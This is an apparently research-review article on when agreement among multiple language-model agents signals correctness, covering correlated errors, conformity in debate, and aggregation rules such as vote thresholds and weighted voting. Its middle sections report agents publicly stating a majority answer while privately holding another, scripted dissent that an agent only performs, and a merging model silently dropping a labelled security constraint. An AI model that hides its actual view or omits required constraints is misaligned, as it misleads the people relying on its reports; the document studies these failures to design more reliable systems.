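effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average of nine models' votes is about as noisy as the average of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the number of models grows, this figure approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred more models of the same kind would add less than half an independent vote. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure for nine models slightly, to 1.94.

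The nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 percent of them. When they split, the majority was still right on 63.1 percent. A split therefore signaled a higher risk of error, and 251 of the 280 wrong majorities came from split votes. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, far above the 0.02 percent expected if the models were independent. These figures combine all splits, so they can't show whether an 8-to-1 vote was more reliable than a 9-to-0 one, as the model of a shared fault would allow.

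All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The figures imply that the models all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these pairs. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so neither the majority nor the dissenters were right.

The "right" label here is only the most popular one among the annotators. The models tended to answer "contradiction", which was involved in about half of the mistakes on pairs that all nine got wrong, and they may apply that label more broadly than the annotators did. But the number of effective votes was just as low (1.99) on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses and the right choice doesn't depend on a poll. On the annotated pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, it was 2.67.

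Kohli's claim that shared difficulty explains only 6.8 percent of the gap is less secure, because Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi's work on image classifiers suggests that what people find unclear only roughly matches what models find unclear. How much of the gap comes from shared difficulty matters for fixing the problem, but a user who sees nine models agree faces a 9 percent error rate either way.

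In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more votes would improve accuracy. They asked five open models 335 yes-or-no questions and sampled each model 25 times, for 125 votes per question. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. None of the five methods they used to combine the votes consistently beat a single sample, and all five methods performed at chance on the forecasts.

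This is good evidence against large gains, but the question sets were small, with 35 expert questions and 100 in each of the other sets. With 100 questions, the margin of error is often 8 to 10 percentage points. One model's majority vote was right on 79.9 percent of the factual questions, compared with 74.0 percent for its average single answer, but the study is too small to show whether such a gain would hold with more questions.

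Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer, by showing them 10,000 strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge can't explain this, but a shared preference for certain letters could. Such habits probably matter most when models are guessing, which is also when a user most needs the vote to be informative.

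When models get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. In the same benchmark, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. So on most of the questions the vote got wrong, a dissenter had the right answer, but the vote count could not show which one.

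*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It finds that the rate is higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Accurate models may agree more often when wrong because the questions they still miss tend to have a tempting wrong option. They don't necessarily produce more unanimous errors overall, because they make fewer errors.

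*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77 on 568 resolved questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise, but the measure can't support that. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half the questions resolve yes, two forecasters who guess randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have an error correlation of about 0.86 without sharing any information or bias.

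### Models that disagree and still share errors

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) stress how much models differ, which seems to conflict with the evidence of shared errors. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which covers expert-level science. On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16 to 66 percent of the questions. Among models that scored above 60 percent, the range was 16 to 38 percent.

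Two models can disagree often even when their errors are strongly correlated. If each is right on 70 percent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average, both are wrong on 17.4 percent of questions, almost twice the 9 percent expected if their errors were independent. Exactly one is wrong on another 25.2 percent, so they disagree on at least a quarter of the questions.

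Yang and Wang also show that the best available estimate can fall outside the range of the models' answers. They reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme in American schools, with eight models scoring the pupils' essays in place of the original human graders. The estimated effect of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. With the human grades it had been 0.44, so a margin of error based on the spread of the models would have excluded the original result. In a second study, about Russian state television, the choice of model changed the conclusion. Results from some models supported the original finding that the news credits officials with good economic news, while results from others suggested that it blames them for bad news.

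### When agreement is a useful signal

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the best case for trusting agreement. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the most common of the 12 answers was right 36.7 percent of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 56.7 percent of the time, the highest accuracy possible with those candidates. On a larger set of 674 olympiad problems, using the panel raised accuracy from 65.4 to 72.6 percent. The gain on GPQA, from 33.3 to 35.9 percent, could be due to chance.

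Unanimous votes were much more reliable than the panel's average, but their reliability varied by subject. The unanimity rates for GPQA and MMLU-Pro in this table are derived from Liu's published error rates.

| Benchmark | Panel's accuracy on all questions | How often the panel was unanimous | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
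| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% |

Programming gave a similar result. When all the models' programs behaved identically on test inputs, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent when the programs' behavior differed.

The GPQA figure comes from only 26 unanimous questions, of which the panel got 20 right. The MMLU-Pro figures look too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Liu's four models, scored 85 percent on MMLU-Pro on its own in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). A panel that includes this model should do better than 45.8 percent, so something in Liu's set-up, perhaps its method of extracting answers, seems to have lowered the scores and may also have inflated the rate of unanimous errors.

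### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The unanimous answers of Liu's models on MATH-500 were almost always right, but unusually independent errors don't explain this. The average error correlation between models from different families was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel. By the Kish formula, four such models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

What differs is whether wrong answers match. The Kish formula counts only whether models are wrong on the same question, but a unanimous error also requires them to give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate of unanimous errors the shared-error floor and models it as

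floor = P(all M models are wrong) × s^M

where s is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the common wrong answer. Suppose four models are all wrong on 10 percent of questions. If s is 0.9, as it might be with one tempting option, they agree on a wrong answer in 6.6 percent of cases. If s is 0.3, they do so in less than 0.1 percent.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and every all-wrong panel is unanimous. All of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' questions were yes-or-no. A mathematics problem can have countless wrong answers, and models that get it wrong usually give different answers. But the same study found that when several models failed a problem from the MATH benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. In Liu's experiment, the unanimous errors on GPQA came from conventions that all the models followed, such as reporting a quantity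 in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

Chen shows that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the agents on a panel are wrong at once. Suppose two agents err independently, each half the time. In one case, a third agent errs only when exactly one of them does. In another, it errs only when both do or neither does. Every pair of agents has zero error correlation in both cases, but all three are never wrong together in the first and are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second. In a test of 67 real models, all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of MATH-500 problems, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations.

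Answer format affects the all-wrong rate. When Chen asked the GPQA questions without answer options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7 percent, much higher than with options. With four options and 67 models, at least one model is likely to guess right. Open answers can make it more common for every agent to be wrong but less common for them all to agree on one wrong answer. The first effect matters to someone who needs at least one agent to be right, and the second to someone who relies on unanimity.

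The studies also use different baselines. Kohli and the Colombian benchmark compare the panel with its best member, while Liu's main comparison is with repeated samples from one model. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability. But often nobody knows in advance which model is strongest, and a single answer from it doesn't show which cases are doubtful. Kohli's panel didn't improve accuracy, but it did help identify doubtful cases, because its unanimous votes were right 28 percentage points more often than its split ones.

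These results apply to agents that answered separately. After a discussion, agents may also agree because they have influenced one another.

To learn how far to trust unanimity in a particular setting, a team has to check many unanimous answers against known outcomes. If 100 unanimous answers all turn out to be right, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. Chen's 5.2 percent comes from 17 problems out of 330, so its 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The checked cases also need to resemble the ones the panel will face. When Liu's panel was unanimous, it was wrong on one answer in 200 in competition mathematics but nearly one in four on the science questions.

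## How discussion among agents removes dissent

After agents have read each other's answers, a 5-to-0 vote may reflect one agent's judgment that the other four adopted. This vote looks the same as one from five agents that answered separately, so a system that treats agreement as evidence has to record each agent's answer before the discussion starts.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how discussion changes agents' votes. Ten copies of one model answered a question, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading one another's answers and reasons. In the control, each agent saw only its own previous answer before revising. On difficult science, logic and accounting questions, an average of 90.1 percent of agents running on Qwen2.5-7B backed the leading answer after debate, compared with 81.7 percent in the control. Accuracy was lower after debate, at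 60.7 percent compared with 66.7 percent. Anyone using agreement to measure confidence would therefore have placed more trust in the less accurate set of answers.

Debate was less accurate than solitary revision for all three models on both benchmarks, although the differences for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. On mathematics problems, the Qwen agents were more accurate after reading solutions to unrelated problems (63.2 percent) than after reading solutions to the problem they were solving (58.8 percent).

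Bertalanič and Fortuna call the exchange between individual Qwen agents constructive because agents corrected 18.9 percent of wrong answers on the science set and abandoned only 12.9 percent of right ones. But the effect on accuracy also depends on how many agents start out right. If 60 of 100 do, about eight lose a right answer and about eight gain one, so the discussion produces agreement without making the agents more accurate.

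Discussion can reduce agreement. Agents running on Ministral-3-8B abandoned 70 percent of their correct answers on the mathematics problems, and agreement fell from 55.2 to 42.3 percent. The models tested were all small, and long prompts may confuse them more easily than they would a stronger model.

Some debate systems already use the agents' initial answers to decide whether to hold a debate. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models answer separately, and if they agree, the system returns their answer without debate. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) starts a debate only when agreement among the initial answers is low.

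### Whether an agent that gives in has changed its mind

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may have been persuaded by the argument or may only be repeating what the others said. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model to tell which had happened. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" The agent answered alone, and then three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that switched to the wrong answer ranged from 8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

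Ni and Zou then decoded the model's internal activations as it gave its second answer, to see whether "Spain" was among the 100 words it was most disposed to produce. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in, the original intermediate step appeared 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The difference was 22 to 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama.

The experiment shows that an agent can state the majority's answer while its activations still represent a step towards a different one. It doesn't show that the agents still believed their first answer, since a model may work out "Spain" by rereading the question. Ni and Zou call it a represented premise, not a belief. They also found that when they hid the agent's own first answer from it, Qwen3.5-4B adopted the majority's answer on 89 percent of questions, compared with 8 percent when it could see its first answer.

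### When a right minority can win

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model to explain why discussion improves accuracy in some studies and lowers it in others. In the model, every agent has a private answer and makes a public statement. In each round, an agent sees the statements of q other agents but not their private answers.

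If an agent's private answer matches the majority of the statements it can see, the agent states that answer. If not, it hides its dissent with probability c by stating the majority's answer. After conforming this way, it adopts the majority's answer as its private answer with probability a. An agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. When it reconsiders, it ends up with the right answer with probability r.

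Suppose nearly the whole team is wrong and a few agents are privately right. Three things can happen to the number of right agents:

- A right agent withholds its answer and internalizes the wrong one. The expected loss is c × a per right agent.
- It states its answer, reconsiders because everyone else disagrees, and ends up wrong. The expected loss is (1 − c) × ρ(1 − r).
- It states its answer and others reconsider. About q agents see the statement, and it makes up 1/q of what each of them sees, so the expected gain is (1 − c) × ρr.

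Mansuri and colleagues combine the last two into a net correction rate, γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1). If one ignores the delay of a round before others read a statement, the number of right agents is multiplied each round by

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The right minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold withholding rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold their answers 40 percent of the time, the minority's growth factor is 1.16 and the minority grows. If they withhold 70 percent of the time, the factor is 0.83 and the minority dies out. Lowering a to 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.75. With a = 0, the threshold is 1, because agents that keep their private answers can still state them in a later round.

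The derivation covers the case where a small minority of agents start out right. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how many agents start out right. The model also requires each agent to see at least three others, and it assumes that agents who reconsider are more likely to end up right than wrong (r > 1/2). If r is one half or less, γ is zero or negative and a small minority that is right can't take over, however openly the agents speak.

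### Measuring withholding in real discussions

To estimate the three rates, Mansuri and colleagues sent each agent two separate requests in every round. In one, they asked for its public statement. In the other, they gave it the same information, told it that nobody would see the reply and asked for its answer. They kept the requests separate because a model that has just given a public answer tends to give a matching private one. They then used a Bayesian method to estimate each rate, with a range, from the counts.

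| Rate | What Mansuri and colleagues counted |
|---|---|
| Withholding, c | Among rounds where the agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority, the share in which it stated the majority's answer |
| Internalization, a | Among those statements, the share in which the private answer from the same round also matched the majority |
| Net correction, γ | How often private answers changed from wrong to right, minus how often they changed from right to wrong, adjusted for the amount of visible dissent |

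The count for c covers more than withholding. It also includes agents that had just changed their minds because of a good argument or new evidence. In models that reason before answering, the private answer had moved to the majority's side in most of these rounds.

The main test was a hidden-profile task, where a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. Five agents formed a hiring panel and had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. They all read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so the findings each of them saw favored the wrong candidate 4 to 3. If no agent had better notes, the pooled findings favored the right candidate 11 to 8. In some runs, one to three agents had enough private findings to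 get the answer alone. Over three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could reveal one note per round.

Nine language models took the test under three conditions. In the first, the instructions asked for honest answers and added, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." The second had no such instruction. In the third, the instructions told agents to defer to the emerging consensus and said they would be judged partly on team cohesion. Withholding rose as the pressure to agree increased. The gain from discussion, meaning the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the first majority, shrank the further withholding rose above a team's own threshold.

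In a follow-up with four models, the researchers controlled the agents' public statements. Replacing every statement with the visible majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain, which was almost guaranteed because a first majority can hardly change if every agent has to repeat it. Replacing each statement with the agent's private answer was a more informative test, and it helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so making them state their private answers could not help. Agents in these models' correct minorities more often changed their private answers than kept quiet about them.

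Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting in one case, increased the gain from discussion in all six models that Mansuri and colleagues tested. It had no consistent effect on withholding, but internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction rose. The reasoning models tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice. The weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

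Reasoning can still be worth leaving on for ordinary questions, where it often improves the agents' first answers. The final result can then be better even if discussion adds less. The hidden-profile task doesn't capture this benefit because it fixes how many agents start out right.

Withholding was also linked to a smaller gain on two other benchmarks, HiddenBench and the medical diagnosis set MedEInst. The relation was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents combine facts from several documents. Net correction was negative there, so the threshold was zero, yet discussion still helped somewhat. Agents wrote free-text answers, which made their wrong answers more varied, and any document an agent revealed stayed visible. Because the mathematical model does not include revealed evidence, it underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong start. Teams that share documents as well as opinions may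 do better than c* implies.

### Giving the agents different underlying models

Agents may also converge because they run on the same model. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, compared a single model with a mix of models on two policy questions with no right answer, one about child welfare and one about housing. Three agents each argued for one option. Seven evaluators, each with an assigned value such as security or pragmatism, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing each other's rankings. In one version every agent ran on Mistral-7B, and in the other each evaluator ran on a different small model.

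Sela's measure of concentration is 14.3 percent when the seven evaluators' first choices split 3-2-2 and 100 percent when they are unanimous. On child welfare, mixing the models lowered concentration from 70.9 to 46.1 percent and the leading option's average support from 5.6 to 4.5 evaluators. On housing, concentration fell from 46.0 to 22.9 percent and average support from 4.5 to 3.4 evaluators.

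The effect is large, but Mistral-7B was the only single-model baseline, and another model alone might have produced more varied rankings. Some of the added disagreement may also be noise. With the same evaluators and assigned values in all 35 runs on housing, the mixed panel chose rent control in 15, public housing in 12 and deregulation in 3, and tied in 5.

Sela also reports three designs that failed. In the first, evaluators read all the others' critiques and reconsidered, and many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. In the second, they read only critiques from evaluators with opposing values, but a single counter-argument still made these small models drop their position. In the third, they checked their own reasoning for consistency, and no vote changed in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position or abandon it entirely, so the final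 design kept the evaluators apart.

Mixing models appears not to reduce convergence on questions with a right answer. Sela cites *A-HMAD*, a 2025 study of mixed-model debate, to support this and suggests that the evidence pulls different models towards the same answer, while on policy questions only their shared training does. Models from different developers also share errors, so they can converge on a wrong answer. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found convergence on open-ended tasks too. Debate among agents from five model families raised quality scores by five to six points compared with voting, but made the answers less diverse.

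Whether a panel of different models looks more accurate depends on the baseline, as it does with votes among separate agents. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that mixing two models in a standard debate improved results by 6.4 percent over the average of the two single-model debates. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared mixed panels with the best single-model panel and in most cases found no improvement. Giving agents that run on the same model different instructions only partly substitutes for mixing models. In *ARMOR-MAD*'s experiments, different instructions helped a single-model panel with arithmetic, but the panel still did far worse than a mixed panel on knowledge questions.

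### Changing what agents read and how they decide

Another remedy keeps the debate but filters the messages. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Diversity-Aware Retention. After each round, a separate language model reads all the answers and the majority vote, then picks the answers that differ most from the majority and from each other. It returns only the ID numbers of the chosen agents, and the system forwards their messages word for word. Agents also see the last majority vote and an uncertainty score for each answer.

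Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy with four agents was:

| Model | Majority vote, no debate | Standard debate | Diversity-Aware Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The method beat the next-best alternative, sometimes another variant of debate, by one to three points. That margin may be slightly inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate method, while a vote without debate has only one round.

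Tests on two of the benchmarks suggest that it matters which messages the filter keeps. On arithmetic with the smallest model, accuracy was 74.7 percent when the filter kept the most different answers and 68.0 percent when it kept similar ones. Accuracy fell to 57.0 percent when the filter had to reproduce the messages instead of picking their ID numbers, because small models garbled the text. The filter was fairly mild, keeping 2.7 to 3.8 messages on average with four agents.

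Limiting how many messages each agent reads seems to help less. On the science questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 85.5 percent of the time when they saw nine other answers, and still did so 77.2 percent of the time when they saw two. Accuracy was never higher than when agents revised their answers alone.

Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, let agents exchange information freely without requiring them to agree. In one simulation, agents controlled drones that responded to disasters shifting around a grid. The agents discussed the situation, then either voted on one plan for everyone or decided individually. The drones covered 95.2 percent of serious disasters when the agents decided individually and 67.9 percent when they voted. Coverage was highest when the agents' choices differed moderately, and lower when they were identical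 or very different.

The simulation favours individual decisions, since a vote sends every drone to the same place while other fires burn. Even drones that moved at random beat the vote, covering 75.4 percent. Drones that never talked covered 84.3 percent, less than those that talked and then decided individually, so discussion helped as long as nobody had to conform afterwards. This supports splitting up when a team can do several things at once. A panel that has to give one answer to one question can't benefit in the same way, but it can still record individual answers after the discussion.

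### Dissent that an agent only performs

Designers sometimes try to prevent false agreement by telling an agent to object. *RedDebate* (2025) includes a "devil" agent told to reject the other agents' answers whether or not they are correct. Such an agent can bring up a point that the others missed, but its vote is not evidence against their answers, because it would object even if they were right.

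Counting a devil's advocate's vote makes the panel look less certain than it should. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and four independent agents, each with an accuracy of 0.7, all say yes, then yes has a 96.7 percent chance of being right. Adding an agent that always objects makes the vote 4 to 1, which the margin formula converts to 92.7 percent, even though the added vote carries no information about the answer. The system should pass on the objector's reasons but leave out its vote. Some of the splits in Jiang's panel may come from its devil's advocate.

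A private query, like the one Mansuri and colleagues used, can help detect both withheld and performed dissent. If an agent objects in public but agrees with the majority when asked alone, without its role instructions, the objection was probably a performance. But the private reply is also just an output, and it can change with the wording of the request. Reading activations, as Ni and Zou did, avoids relying on the reply but requires access to the model's internals.

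Sela used a stronger model to check whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned value. The checker saw the value and the reasoning but not the vote. When two evaluators with opposing values agreed and at least one had weak reasoning, Sela classed the agreement as suspect. This applied to 21.0 percent of the pairs on child welfare and 7.6 percent on housing. A second checker from another developer gave similar scores (correlations of 0.74 and 0.88). The test measures how faithfully an agent argues from its assigned value, so a devil's advocate that argued well would pass it.

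*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tests whether an argument affects the agent that reads it. The agent records its position, reads a message and then rates how far it still agrees with what it wrote. For comparison, other messages are filler of the same length as the argument, made by repeating a meaningless sentence about the moderator noting the time. If the filler changes the ratings as much as the argument does, the argument's content probably didn't move the agent. A persuasive argument can still be wrong, so where the right answers are known, it also helps to count how often agents abandon them when others disagree, as *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) does.

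## Aggregation rules that keep the minority view

Keeping agents apart preserves their dissent, but a majority vote discards it when the system combines their answers. Other aggregation rules can withhold an answer that has too little support, report the minority's view next to the majority's, allow the minority's answer to win, or give every agent's reasoning to a final model.

### Answering only above a vote threshold

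The simplest of these rules sets a minimum number of votes, k. The system queries n agents separately and counts the votes for each answer. If one answer has at least k votes and more than any other, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, judge this rule by three measures. Yield is the share of questions the panel answers, accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and trust is the share of its answers that are correct. In their model, each question has one tempting wrong answer. The question's bewilderment η is the chance that an agent gives some other wrong answer, and its deceptiveness δ is the chance that the agent otherwise gives the tempting one. An agent is therefore right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ) and gives the tempting answer with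 probability (1 − η)δ.

With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.25, each agent is right 60 percent of the time and gives the tempting answer 20 percent of the time. For a panel of five, their formulas give:

| Votes required | Yield | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.0% | 68.3% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 33.7% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 99.6% |

Raising the vote threshold can only remove answers, right or wrong. It increases trust only when the right answer is the more popular one, because it then removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. When δ is 0.75, the tempting wrong answer gets 60 percent of the votes, and raising the threshold from three votes to five lowers trust from 7.8 percent to 0.4 percent.

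Suppose a fifth of the questions are deceptive in this way and the rest resemble those in the table. Trust is then 75 percent at three votes and 80 percent at five. No threshold can raise it above 80 percent, because the deceptive questions reach the threshold as often as the others.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested the rule with 50 copies of Llama3-70B on arithmetic without written working. Stricter thresholds raised trust from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on expressions with several operations. They then had the smaller Llama3-8B extract three findings from 500 reports on heart-surgery patients:

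| Finding | Single model's accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Trust at strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction (how much blood the heart pumps out) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Leaking of the mitral valve | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Voting alone helped little, but abstaining made the remaining answers much more reliable. The researchers call the loss of yield relatively modest, but a hospital would have to measure that loss on its own reports, since someone has to read each report the panel leaves unanswered. The hospital would also need reports with known answers to choose k.

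Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested the strictest threshold, unanimity, on medical images. They trained 1,500 models in groups of 50, and the models within a group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiment, almost all the models in each group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet they gave conflicting diagnoses on 1.2 percent of images in one group that classified blood cells and on 50 percent in one that classified breast ultrasounds. Panels of two, five or ten models answered only if all members agreed. Their answers were right more often than a single model's, and in most groups the answers depended less on which models were on the panel.

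Chest X-rays were the most important exception, because every model gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images and the panels therefore agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. The models shared a pretrained network, training images and labels, so such errors are unsurprising. The labels may also have contributed, since Lockfisch and colleagues converted "uncertain" training labels to "yes" for three of the five conditions they tested and to "no" for the other two. Any mistake this introduced would have reached all the models. Switching to a larger network raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7 to 91.1 percent but left accuracy on X-rays at about 83 percent.

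### Reporting the minority's answer next to the majority's

A system can also always give an answer and show the dissenting ones with it. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes this for medical diagnosis. Each model receives the same case and returns possible diagnoses with a confidence score. The system sorts the diagnoses by the share of models that suggested them: primary (at least 30 percent), alternative (10 to 29 percent) and minority (under 10 percent). The doctor sees all three groups, with notes on where each model's training data came from.

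The researchers give the invented example of a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models suggest viral myocarditis, pericarditis, an anxiety disorder and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that is more common in his region. A system that gave only one diagnosis might omit familial Mediterranean fever, which is the reason to order a genetic test.

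In a demonstration of MEDLEY, a conceptual framework, more than 30 language models diagnosed 12 invented cases. Agreement ranged from 48 percent for dementia with Lewy bodies to 95 percent for Behçet's disease and sarcoidosis. These figures show how often the models disagreed, but not how often a minority diagnosis would have been right for a real patient, or whether doctors who saw the report would decide better. Abtahi and colleagues say the system is not a validated clinical tool.

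The cut-offs also work only with a large panel. With ten or fewer models, a single vote is at least 10 percent, so no diagnosis can fall into the minority group. In a large panel, that group can collect invented diagnoses. If each of 30 models had an independent 5 percent chance of inventing a diagnosis that no other model suggested, 79 percent of reports would contain at least one. Abtahi and colleagues accept this and treat such inventions as hypotheses for the doctor to check, though checking them takes time.

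*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (David Liu, 2026) describes a system called Meta Council, in which each agent gets a detailed professional role and has to list points of dissent along with its analysis. A separate synthesis model weights the analyses and combines them into one document with a confidence score, a table of risks and a section headed "Dissenting Views".

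Liu ran more than 450 benchmark tests in six fields. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the synthesis was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a majority vote and 50 percent for the single best agent's answer. The synthesis got every business question right, but the single agent did better in law (75 to 50 percent) and software engineering (80 to 50 percent). These round percentages suggest that each field had few questions, so the differences between fields may be due to chance. On free-text tasks, the synthesis scored 29 to 58 percent higher than the single agent on a measure of similarity in meaning.

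The main results don't cover the dissent section, so we don't know whether it was accurate or helped anyone decide. For questions with fixed options, the results suggest taking the answer from the vote, which did slightly better, and using the synthesis model only to explain the dissent. Some of that dissent may not reflect real disagreement, since every agent has to list objections.

A model that writes up the combined result can also drop an agent's requirements. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted identifiable requirements in agents' instructions and traced what happened to them. In one case, one of three agents specified that a company should keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. GPT-4.1 mini, which merged the three outputs, produced a full implementation plan that included neither requirement. In another case, the merged configuration left out a rule about approved software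 sources, even though an agent had labelled it a "Critical Security Constraint".

A synthesis model can also blur a conflict into wording that everyone could accept. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes a gate that publishes a synthesis only if its content can be traced to the agents' statements. Otherwise, the system issues a "Divergence Report" that sets out the conflicting positions and the missing evidence. An easier safeguard is to copy the dissenting agent's own words into the report, as Nguyen and colleagues' filter does with messages in a debate.

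### Letting an informed minority win

The surprisingly popular rule (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) can choose an answer that most people reject. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the surprisingly popular rule with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes. Suppose six people out of ten say yes and four say no. The six expect little disagreement and predict that 90 percent will say yes. The four know this mistake is common and predict 70 percent. The average prediction for yes is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7) / 10, or 82 percent, but only 60 percent said yes. "No" got 40 percent, more than the predicted 18 percent, so the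 rule picks "no".

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the version with two possible answers. Suppose everyone knows that 40 percent of people would say "no" if "no" were right, and 5 percent would if "yes" were right. Nobody is certain which is right, so each person predicts that the share saying "no" will be somewhere between 5 and 40 percent. The actual share is then above the average prediction if "no" is right and below it if "yes" is right. With a large enough crowd that meets these assumptions, the rule finds the right answer even when most people are wrong.

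The rule has not transferred well to AI. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested it with other methods on language models, and none of the methods consistently beat a single sample. The rule depends on a minority that knows the answer and knows that others will get it wrong. If models learned the same false claim from similar training text, there may be no such minority.

### Weighting agents without an answer key

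A minority may also deserve to win because its members are more accurate. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, work out how much more an accurate agent's vote should count. For a question with K options, an agent with accuracy x gets the weight

w = ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

The system adds up the weights behind each option and picks the highest total. On a yes-or-no question, an agent with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with 0.7 has a weight of 0.85. The stronger agent therefore outvotes two weaker ones, with a combined weight of 1.69, but loses to three. With four options, the weights are 3.30 and 1.95, so two weaker agents win with 3.89. Agents that err independently are less likely to choose the same wrong option when there are more options, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

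Ai and colleagues prove that no rule based on the same votes and accuracies is right more often than the one they call Optimal Weight, provided that the agents' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. If all the agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote. Under the proof's assumptions, a minority should win only if its members have a better record than the majority's.

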